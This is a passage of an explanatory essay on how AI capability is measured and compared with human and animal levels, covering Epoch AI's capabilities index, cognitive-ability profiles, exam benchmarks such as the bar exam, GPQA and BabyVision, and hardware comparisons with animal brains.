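Progress was faster in later years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit was two straight lines that meet in April 2024, with gains of 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterward. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size of the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its start. Epoch AI did not compare this fit with a smooth curve, so it is unclear whether progress changed speed suddenly or had been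 accelerating all along.

The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. Since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, while the best non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored a record 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. They put the previous record, held by Astra, at 169. The record therefore rose by five points in about two months, when the trend since 2024 would have added two or three. Bogaart et al. caution that this is just one data point.

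Astra has had at least three scores, although the model itself hasn't changed. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave it 166, and other Epoch AI figures from the same autumn were 167 and then 169. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new data, and in November it also changed its statistical method, so scores from different editions are hard to compare. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, shows GPT-4 at 122 and the new record at 174, a rise of 52 points. Using GPT-4's older score of 125.8 would make the rise about 48.

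The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a probability for each possible score. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Astra, for instance, has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

A week after Fable 5.2's score came out, Tim H (2026) pointed out a weakness at the top of the scale in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score doesn't correspond to any particular ability. We could clip the score to just below 100%, but a small change in where we clip it makes a large difference to the estimated ability. With a slope of 1, clipping to 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the difficulty of the test, and clipping to 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. This matters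 most for the newest models, which get the most perfect scores.

### What the points do not mean

Only differences between scores on Epoch AI's scale have a meaning, as with temperatures in Celsius. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, because Epoch AI could have set the two models at 50 and 30 without changing anything else.

The scores also look like IQs, and Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because its designers wanted it to measure a broad ability instead of particular skills. But while an IQ of 130 is about two standard deviations above the average person's, an ECI of 130 means a model is about as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike scales normed on the world population, the index includes no people, so a score of 174 can't be ranked above or below a PhD's ability.

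Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 on its index should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. If so, the index is an interval scale, unlike the human-comparison ladder. But the equal spacing comes from assuming that scores follow a logistic curve. With a different curve, the same results could put the models in the same order with different distances between them. The logistic curve is a sensible choice, and psychologists use it for human tests, but we can't confirm from the scores alone that ten points is the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

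Steady progress on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, can be exponential progress on another measure. When the ECI launched, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. At that ratio, a year's gain of 15 points would double the time horizon three times, an increase of about eightfold.

One number works well for comparing AI models with one another. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for some subjects, on the same scale as the main one. Lee gave Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three ahead in software engineering, so the separate index is more useful for choosing a programming model. Still, these gaps are small compared with the gap between either model and GPT-4.

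Epoch AI warns that very specialised models may score low despite being excellent in their own field, and that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

### Profiles of separate abilities

Other researchers have used human psychology to give each model a set of scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Each ability is worth ten points, so a system that passes everything scores 100.

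| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The list's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a sceptic about AI progress, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning. They found that GPT-5's abilities were uneven. It got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, which includes recalling a story or a user's correction some time later.

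The total score doesn't show most of this. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from storing memories, retrieving them or speed. The score rises from 45% to 90% if we count only the first four abilities in the table, but from 20% to 27% if we count only the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues gave all ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth.

A young child might match GPT-4's total with a nearly opposite profile, earning most of the points by remembering, hearing and seeing. So GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't put it at the level of a teenager.

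Burnell, who led the 2023 factor study, has since worked at Google DeepMind on a framework that avoids adding abilities together. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose giving AI systems and a large sample of adults the same secret tasks under the same conditions. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. A system that beat more than half the sample on nine faculties but less than half on the tenth would count as having a significant weakness, however high its other nine scores were.

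This would be a much better human baseline than most benchmarks have, but it is still only a plan, and the paper's profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also worry about construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A model might pass a reasoning test because it has seen similar questions before.

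Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled real systems in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They explain the idea with a high jumper. We can tell whether she can clear a particular bar if we know that she can jump two metres, but not if we know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because we don't know how high those bars were.

They applied this to 18 capabilities, such as working memory and understanding what other people think. For each one, they wrote a scale from 0 (not needed) to 5 (a demand that only a small minority of people could meet). A language model used these scales to grade the questions in existing benchmarks, and the researchers estimated how high a demand each of six AI systems could handle. Separately, 410 employees in six fields rated how much each capability mattered in their work. Combining the estimates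 with these ratings gives a score for how well a system suits a job, but not whether it is good enough to do it.

The systems' performance varied more between capabilities than between model families, so models from rival companies tend to be good and bad at the same things.

### From a general factor to a rung

That result helps explain how AI can have both a strong general factor and a jagged profile. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a mathematics test and 10, 15 and 20 on a memory test. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor captures 100% of the variation. Yet all three models do well on mathematics and very poorly on memory. Factor analysis can't detect this gap because it first adjusts the scores so that every test has the same average.

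A test that every model fails completely has even less effect. If all the scores are zero, there is no variation to analyse, so the researcher has to leave the test out. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so including that ability in a comparison of the two would not have weakened the general factor. Most of the benchmarks in these studies don't test long-term memory storage.

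A general factor shows that models which do better on some tests usually do better on the rest, but it doesn't show why. If we gave the same tests to children aged five to seventeen, we would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age. The amount of training could have a similar effect among models. Krakauer's correction for release date removes some of this effect, but models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. Unlike the people in a psychologist's sample, models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same famous benchmarks.

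The general factor in AI also may not be the same as the one in people. A general factor ranks the members of one group, and another group's factor can have a different cause. Psychologists have found a general factor among mice too, as Krakauer notes, but nobody thinks the smartest mice are close to the human range.

To conclude from a single factor in test scores that AI rises steadily through animal, student and expert levels, we would need to know that tests that are harder for people are generally harder for AI too. Astra's results on research mathematics and unfamiliar games are an exception, but we don't know whether such exceptions are rare.

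Researchers could check whether AI ability fits human levels by giving a wide range of secret tests to people at every school level and to models of every generation. They could then use Ho and colleagues' method to estimate each test's difficulty twice, once from the people's results and once from the models'. If the two sets of estimates matched closely, an ability score would correspond to a level, and the sequence of levels would be a fair summary. If they didn't, AI could rise smoothly on its own scale for years without ever being at the level of a ten-year-old or a student. Nobody would have to take every test, because different people could answer different questions, as Prunty and colleagues suggest.

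A second experiment could test what causes the factor. Developers could take two copies of a model and give one a lot of extra training in mathematics. If its memory, social understanding and skill at new games also improved, that would be evidence of a real general ability. If only its mathematics improved, the factor would look more like a result of developers improving everything at once.

Google DeepMind's plan would provide some of the human data for the first experiment, but only from adults who have finished secondary school. That data could show where a model ranks among those adults. Comparisons at the lower levels would require data from children.

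## Whether exam scores place AI at a student's level

Unlike most AI benchmarks, school and professional exams come with the results of thousands of people who took the same test. When a model passes an exam that new lawyers have to pass, it is natural to conclude that the model is about as capable as a new lawyer. Whether that follows depends on why we draw the same conclusion about people who pass.

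### Why exams work for people

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use, consists of 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two longer tasks, such as writing a memo or a letter to a client. It doesn't test whether candidates can interview a client, negotiate, or remember what a partner asked for a few days earlier. Employers still treat a pass as a sign that someone can do these things or will soon learn.

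An exam score can indicate a person's wider ability partly because the questions are a sample of the syllabus. A candidate who gets 70% right would probably get about 70% on a different set from the same syllabus. Inferring skills that the exam doesn't test relies on those skills being correlated with exam scores in people. If exam scores and skill with clients have a correlation of r, the best guess for a candidate who scores z standard deviations above average is that her skill with clients is r × z standard deviations above average. With r at 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on the exam should be about one above average with clients.

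That r comes from data on people and reflects how they learn law. They spend years reading cases, arguing about them and having their mistakes corrected, which builds many skills at once. Among machines that learned some other way, r could be much lower or even zero. An exam can therefore measure legal ability well in people but poorly in machines, which is a problem of construct validity.

### How a machine can score well without the ability

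The simplest way is to have seen the questions before. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of an exam and can solve a share a of the rest, then

score = m + (1 − m)a.

A model that has memorised 40% of the answers and can solve half of the other questions scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. A student who scored 70% on unseen questions would be considerably better at the subject than the model. New questions remove the model's advantage, but only until they appear in the next model's training data.

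A language model's vast knowledge also makes its exam scores harder to compare with a student's, even though drawing on knowledge is legitimate. Few people can remember thousands of legal rules without understanding how they fit together, so examiners who test memory also learn something about understanding. A language model has been trained on far more legal text than any student has read, so recalling a rule is weaker evidence that it understands the rule.

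In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, which is how she actually uses it. Exams measure performance, and examiners infer competence from it. Examiners know what usually distorts people's scores, such as nerves, illness or cheating, and can plan for it. Models' scores can be distorted in less familiar ways. A small change of wording may make a model fail a question it could otherwise answer, and a clue in the answer options may let it choose correctly without being able to solve the problem. The score doesn't reveal these effects, but researchers can detect them by varying the questions.

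### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, in about the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, had scored 213, in about the bottom 10%. This became one of the best-known claims about GPT-4.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, examined where the percentile came from in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). It seemed to match figures for the February sitting in Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of the February candidates are people who failed in July and are trying again. They score much lower than the July candidates, so a given score looks better beside theirs. Martínez worked out where 298 would fall in other groups:

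| Comparison group | Percentile on the whole exam | Percentile on the written part |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Martínez estimated the figures in the last two rows from national data and several statistical assumptions. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted its score on the written part, because the marking had not followed the official procedure. The percentiles in the last column may therefore be wrong too.

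The bottom row compares GPT-4 with qualified lawyers. GPT-4 scored near the middle of that group overall, but well below most of them in writing. The written part is also the closest to lawyers' daily work, so the overall percentile overstated how well GPT-4 could do the work that a client would care about most.

GPT-4 did pass the exam, since its score of 298 was above the pass mark in every state that used it. But GPT-4 had only the score, and states normally also require a law degree and a character check before they license someone. These provide evidence about skills the exam leaves out.

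GPT-4 is now obsolete, and these percentiles don't show how well current models perform. People can still easily make the same mistake, because they may not notice that a percentile depends partly on who else took the exam.

### GPQA and "PhD level"

People who claim that AI has reached PhD level often cite the science test GPQA. David Rein and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, used the freelancing site Upwork to hire experts who had PhDs or were working towards them. The experts wrote the questions and checked one another's. They scored 65% on questions in their own field, or 74% after Rein's team discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, and random guessing would give 25%.

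Most companies report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen largely because the experts agreed on the answer and most outsiders got it wrong. The original experts scored about 81% on it, but that baseline is too high because their own answers helped select the questions. OpenAI later recruited PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored about 70%, which is why people quote different expert baselines for GPQA.

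Current systems score higher than all of them. In July, Kimi (2026), a brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published a table in which six leading models scored between 91.0% and 94.1%, a difference of about six questions. In August, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported 89.2% for an open model about a hundredth the size of Kimi's newest.

AI is well above PhD level at answering these questions, but universities award a PhD for several years of original research, which is a broader achievement. GPT-5.2 did far worse on FrontierScience's research tasks than on GPQA. We would need PhDs' scores on the same tasks to know how bad its result was, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a GPQA score as a measure of research ability. A high GPQA score also doesn't support Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a PhD-level expert "in anything".

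A model can also improve a lot at practical work while its exam score barely changes. Between two versions of Qwen's small model, the GPQA Diamond score rose from 87.8% to 89.2%, or about three questions. The score on JobBench, a set of professional tasks, rose from 21.8 to 33.4, and the score on the company's own software engineering test rose from 49.3 to 79.0.

### Who the humans were

The experts behind GPQA are better documented than the people in most human baselines. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and argued that researchers should measure them more rigorously and report them more openly. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, summarise the faults that such reviews have found: samples were small or chosen for convenience, people and models answered different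 sets of questions, and reports left out the uncertainty in the human score.

The average score of a small group is imprecise because people's scores vary. If individual scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five people has a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with about three for 100 people. A model that beats the average of five people by ten points may therefore be no better than people in general.

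A large sample does not make up for poor recruitment. Romero and colleagues complain that researchers often recruit whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. One of the better datasets in their own study comes from nearly 97,000 people in 199 countries, but about three-quarters of them were in the United States, and most were students.

*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built from psychology experiments, is a carefully documented example of mismatched tests. Its developers did not have people complete their versions of the tasks. Of the 31 human baselines for one part of the benchmark, they calculated 24 from the original experimenters' released data, took three from published statistics, and set the other four themselves. In a visual recognition task, they replaced the original photographs with images that are probably easier, so people would likely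 beat the published human score. An AI system that matched that score could still be worse than people at the new task. The developers plan to collect human data for all ten tasks.

A few lines in each report would help readers spot such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, calls for reports to state how many people were in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how researchers recruited them. Reports should also state how long these people had, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Without these details, it is hard to interpret a general claim such as the one in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) that AI is "surpassing human-level performance", because we don't know which humans AI has surpassed.

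### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose replacing these scattered groups with a single one, the world population. They would give each test question a level according to the share p of all living people who could answer it under exam conditions:

L = −log_B(p).

B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, everyone can answer a question at level 0, a tenth of people can answer one at level 1, and a hundredth can answer one at level 2. On this scale, a system's level would mean the same thing on any test, regardless of how hard the test was or who had taken it before.

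One question from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, gives the formula n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps a man takes per minute and P is the length of his pace in metres. Students must calculate how fast Bernard, whose pace is 0.80 metres, walks in metres per minute and in kilometres per hour.

n = 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute

112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres a minute

89.6 × 60 / 1,000 = about 5.4 kilometres an hour

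In the PISA sample, 19% of pupils got this question right. If 19% of the world's people could, its level in base 10 would be −log₁₀(0.19), or about 0.72. But a world sample would include young children, people who never went to school and adults who have forgotten their algebra. If only 5% of them could solve it, its level would be 1.3.

The proposal builds on an existing system that rates questions from 0 to 5 on 18 demands, such as quantitative reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. Romero and colleagues found that the steps on these scales were very unequal. One step up the scale for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, divided the estimated share of people who succeed by about 32. One step up in quantitative reasoning divided it by only 1.7, and four steps by about nine.

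This is the same spacing problem that the human-comparison ladder has, but here it can be measured. Romero and colleagues correct for it by giving each scale its own base. After this correction, current AI was further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities, as we would expect if exams that reward knowledge make AI look more capable than it is. However, the fits behind the corrections are rough, and the one for social reasoning sloped the wrong way, probably because it had too few hard questions.

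Using everyone alive as the reference group makes "human level" a low standard, since the group includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues reply that the choice of reference group only sets the units, much as the size of the Earth once set the length of the metre. Researchers can still place any group on the scales, such as 15-year-olds or PhDs, and compare AI with that group one ability at a time. A "high school student" would then have a separate level for each ability instead of one overall level.

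Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues have a language model estimate how that population would do. They give the model the question, a known group's score and a description of that group. To test the method, they had models predict a full sample's known results from those of one subgroup. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the best model's predictions were within three percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's score unadjusted would have been off by nearly seven.

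The method did much worse on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The five models' predictions correlated with the real results at 0.53 to 0.71, while each country's own unadjusted scores correlated at 0.83. The correlation for the predictions was about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western, English-speaking countries but about 0.02 in another group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, so for that second group the predictions were useless for judging which questions were hard.

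Estimating the world's score is harder still, and the five models' estimates varied widely. For 57 TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates of the world's score differed from the pupils' actual results by about nine points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. Some difference is reasonable because most people are not schoolchildren, but the other four models' estimates must have been at least 34 points away from DeepSeek's on average. Until researchers test people outside the usual groups, the levels will partly reflect language models' estimates of how people would perform.

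### Puzzles for young children

If AI rises through animal, student and expert levels in order, a model that outperforms PhDs should easily pass tests for small children. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 388 picture puzzles modelled on textbooks for under-12s and tests of early visual development. The puzzles require very little language or knowledge, and include spotting small differences, following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and completing patterns.

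Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12) had one 45-minute class period to do a 20-puzzle version of the test. Sixteen adults with university degrees did all 388 puzzles and averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% on the full set, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On the short version, most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini was consistently above that level, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

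GPT-5.2 scored above the experts on GPQA and far below any ordinary adult on puzzles from children's books. Among people, only those with seriously impaired eyesight have scores like these.

The overall gap is more reliable than the exact ages, because a difference of 20 percentage points on a 20-puzzle test is only four puzzles, and all the children came from one school. Gemini beat the three-year-olds, so if Gemini did about as well on the short version as on the full one, they got fewer than half the puzzles right. That makes it hard to believe Chen and colleagues' claim that three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly".

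In one of the puzzles, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini switched lines at a crossing and sent the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. Chen and colleagues think the models turn pictures into something like a verbal description and lose the details they need. A child can trace the line with a finger, but the models had to answer in words, so they may detect more than they can express. The researchers therefore had image generators draw the answers to some of the puzzles. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved a maze. These were different systems from the ones that answered in words, so the result doesn't settle whether those models detect more than they can express, but it gives no evidence that they do.

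Scores then rose very fast. Qwen's August figures, for models answering without the help of computer code, also show how little a GPQA score reveals about these puzzles:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 90.3% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.8% | 28.9% |

The model with the best science score, on GPQA, has the worst puzzle score. For these four models, knowing the GPQA score would not have helped anyone guess the puzzle score. But four models are too few to establish a pattern, and Qwen has an interest in a comparison that its own models win.

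With a tool for running code, Qwen3.8-27B's score rises to 85.6%. In Kimi's July table, five models that could use Python scored between 81.2% and 90.5%, with Claude Fable 5 highest and close to the adults' score. Most of the gap on this benchmark closed within about half a year. But AI passed the PhDs on GPQA before it caught up with six-year-olds on the puzzles, the reverse of the order expected if AI rose steadily from student to expert level.

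It is also unclear whether the models now see as well as a child. With code, a model can enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel, which is fine for anyone who just needs the answer. But we expect a six-year-old who can follow a tangled line to find a matching sock too, and a model's success with a line-tracing program gives no reason to expect the same of the model. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, since Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 extra ones for training experiments. On another test of basic perception, which Kimi built for its own use, the same five models scored only 47% to 60%. Kimi gives no human score for that test, so it may just be harder.

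### Whether exam gains predict anything

We can still learn something about AI's progress from exam scores without using them to place it at a student's level, provided that the questions are new and the scores have room to rise. GPT-4 scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, and that rise didn't depend on whether the other candidates were taking the exam for the first time. GPT-4 was also better at many other things.

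Across the six models in Kimi's table, the correlation between GPQA Diamond and JobBench scores is about zero. This may be because all six score so close to the top of GPQA that their differences are mostly luck. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are further from the maximum, ranging from 41% to 53% for the five models with published results, and their correlation with JobBench is about 0.7. With only five models, a correlation that large can easily arise by chance, and JobBench is itself a benchmark, so this is only a reason to do a proper study.

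Employers have long run such studies on people. They record test scores when they hire, measure how well the recruits do the job later, and check whether the same score predicts the same performance in different groups. Researchers could treat AI models as another group. They might give a newly written bar exam to 300 new lawyers and 30 models, then assign all of them the same kinds of legal work for several months. Senior lawyers who didn't know which work came from a machine would decide whether each document was good enough to send. For people and models separately, the researchers would fit

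share of documents accepted = a + b × exam score.

If the two lines coincided, a model with a new lawyer's score would be at a new lawyer's level for that work. The models' line might instead be parallel to the people's but lower. Suppose every ten extra exam points went with five more acceptable documents per hundred, and models produced 20 fewer per hundred than people with the same score. A model would then need 40 more points than a person to produce as many acceptable documents, but its exam scores would still track its progress. If the models' line were flat, their exam scores would not predict how well they did the work.

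As in Krakauer's study, the researchers would also need to account for each model's release date. Otherwise, exam scores could seem to predict performance on legal work when they only reflected how new the model was.

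## Whether AI can be placed at an animal's level

An exam can compare an AI system with a student but not with a rat, so people who call a machine "rat-level" must be comparing something else. Some mean that its hardware can do as much computing as a rat's brain. Others mean that it can do what a rat does, such as finding food in an unfamiliar building and getting home again. A machine can have that much computing power and still be far from able to do what a rat does.

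### A rat's worth of computing

Hans Moravec, who ranked his robots with guppies, based his animal comparisons on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because scientists understand fairly well what it computes. Its circuits watch about a million small regions of the scene and check each one for edges and movement about ten times a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least a hundred instructions for each check, so the retina is worth

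1,000,000 regions × 10 checks a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. He then scaled this up by weight. The retina's processing circuits weigh about 0.02 grams, which makes a gram of nerve tissue worth 50,000 MIPS. A human brain of 1,500 grams comes to 75 million MIPS, which Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rounded up to 100 million. He put a rat at 50,000 MIPS, counting its brain as one gram.

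Moravec called this a "risky extrapolation". It assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, although most of the brain is much less well understood.

The estimate gave him a ladder for robots:

| Animal | Computing power (MIPS) | What Moravec expected of a robot with that power |
|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 1,000 | Map a room in detail and find its way around |
| Lizard | 5,000 | Do almost any simple chore that someone has programmed |
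| Mouse | 100,000 | Adapt, and learn slowly from rewards and punishments |
| Monkey | 5 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing actions in a simulation |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise |

He expected the lizard-like robot by about 2010 and the humanlike one by 2040, with the other two in between. He gave the mouse twice the computing power of the rat, although a rat's brain is several times heavier. Such errors don't move his dates much, because computing power for a given price was doubling every year in the 1990s. At that rate, a fivefold error moves a date by a little over two years.

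The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec expected. He estimated that personal computers in 1999 were a million times too weak to match a human brain, a gap of 20 doublings that he expected to close in two or three decades. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision arithmetic operations a second, which is ten times Moravec's figure for a human and 20,000 times his figure for a rat. The chip costs far more than a personal computer, and its operations are simpler than the instructions he was counting. But even if it took a thousand operations to equal one instruction, the chip would still have 20 times his figure for a rat.

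Robots did not advance as fast as the hardware. Moravec correctly predicted small vacuum cleaners that fit under furniture, learn the layout of a home and return to a dock to recharge. But the lizard-like robot he expected in 2010, which could do almost any simple chore, still does not exist. Companies have invested billions of dollars in humanoid robots, but training them to iron or stack a dishwasher safely is still difficult and expensive, according to a 2026 BBC interview reprinted in Sigmalive's *The future of AI*.

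In 1999 Moravec wrote that if he was wrong and computing power was not enough, people would one day find animal or human skills that robots lacked even when they had the power of a whole brain. That is a fair description of robots in 2026. His estimate of the brain's power may be too low, or engineers may not have found the right programs and training, so the missing skills don't prove that brains contain some special ingredient. In either case, hardware that matches a rat's brain by his estimate doesn't make a machine rat-level in any useful sense.

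Other hardware comparisons match the same machines to different animals. Moravec also compared the bits of memory in large computers with the neurons in the largest nervous systems of each era. Nervous systems grew from a few hundred neurons in worms 570 million years ago to 20 billion in apes 30 million years ago. Computers went from a few hundred bits in 1940 to tens of billions in 2000. Both grew by about eight orders of magnitude, but nervous systems took 540 million years and computers took 60, so he concluded that computers were repeating the evolution of the mind about ten million times as fast. By this measure he expected ordinary computers to match a human's 100 billion neurons by about 2005, five years before he expected his robots to match a lizard. He admitted that pairing one bit with one neuron was arbitrary and said that only the rate of growth mattered.

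Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, made a similar calculation for cats. A cat has about 800 million neurons with roughly 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion in total. According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, or 1.76 trillion in total. LeCun asked why language models weren't as smart as a cat if they were already the size of a cat's brain, and concluded that something big was missing.

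Liberman (2024), in *LLM vs. a cat?*, replied that a connection between two living cells is far more complicated than one number in a model, and that there are reasons to think the extra complexity matters. Readers of the post added that a cat uses most of its brain for seeing, hearing and moving, which a language model doesn't have to do. The first objection would make GPT-4 effectively smaller than a cat's brain, whereas the second would mean it had more capacity than the cat for everything else.

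### Bees and image classifiers

A comparison of computing power means more when the animal and the machine do the same task. An intern at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for a task that both bees and AI systems had been tested on, and chose learning to sort pictures into categories from very few examples. The comparison was meant to check Bio Anchors, a forecast that uses brains to estimate how much computation powerful AI will need.

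The bee results came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze and passed a sample picture. In the next chamber it could see four more pictures, each with a tube beside it, and only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During three days of training, the correct picture was always identical to the sample, and each bee earned about 80 rewards. The researchers then changed the pictures so that the correct one was a different picture from the same category as the sample.

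The bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody had trained them to sort by category, so this is impressive generalisation. An image classifier that Lee and colleagues published in 2019 was about as accurate on a roughly similar task and, by the intern's estimate, used about a thousandth as much computation.

The equal accuracy is hard to interpret, because a score that depends on eyesight and mood is a poor measure of how well a bee's brain can classify. If a bee that doesn't recognise the right picture picks one of the four at random, a score of 60% means that it recognised the right one on about 47% of its visits, since 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.25 is about 0.60. The bees did no better when they only had to find an identical picture, so the difficulty was probably not in the categories. The pictures were far away, and the intern estimated that a bee saw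 each one at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels. Some bees may also have known the answer and flown somewhere else.

The thousandfold difference in computation is no more reliable. The classifier's developers built it for this kind of task, while a bee uses the same brain to fly, navigate and find flowers. One reader thought the estimate was too favorable to the classifier by a factor of about 50 as a guide to building machines with broader abilities. Bees also needed far fewer examples, though evolution may have given them a head start. The comparison does support the claim that a machine can match an insect at one task without more computing power than the insect has. It can't show that the machine is at a bee's level, because it leaves out almost everything else a bee does.

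### Testing machines as psychologists test animals

Psychologists who study animals have spent a century designing tests for subjects that can't read instructions. In 2019 a group of AI researchers and psychologists began rebuilding these tests inside a video game. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced the game and argued that even non-human animals could solve a wider range of tasks than the AI systems of the time, despite those systems' achievements at chess.

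The player, which can look like a hedgehog, a panda or a pig, moves around a fenced arena and collects food within a time limit. The score starts at zero and falls by 1/t at each step, where t is the number of steps allowed, according to *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a later version of the game. A player that reaches food worth one point after 50 of 250 steps therefore scores 1 − 50/250 = 0.8. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes to copy almost any laboratory set-up.

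One task tests object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The player can't move at first and watches a ball of food drop behind a wall. It then has to find the ball. Psychologists have given versions of this test to human infants, several primates and four species of parrot. The main set of 900 tasks also covers spatial reasoning, working memory, a sense of number and tool use. The organisers kept the tasks secret until after a competition for AI developers, so nobody could train a system on them.

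Children did better than AI systems when Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues tested both on a selection of the tasks in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022). They compared more than fifty children aged six to ten with 30 systems, including the competition's two best. The systems were about as good as the children at moving to food they could see, but much worse at taking detours and at finding food that had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly when they had to use a tool, which suggests that some of the tasks are hard or confusing for anyone.

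Researchers have tested newer systems on the game too. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tested DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind agent that learns by predicting the results of its actions, and wrote that some of the game's experiments were still too difficult for the best systems. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (2024), Mecattaf and colleagues gave language models control of the player. The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children outperformed them. Those models are now about two years old, and leading models improved greatly on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 during 2026, so today's may well do better.

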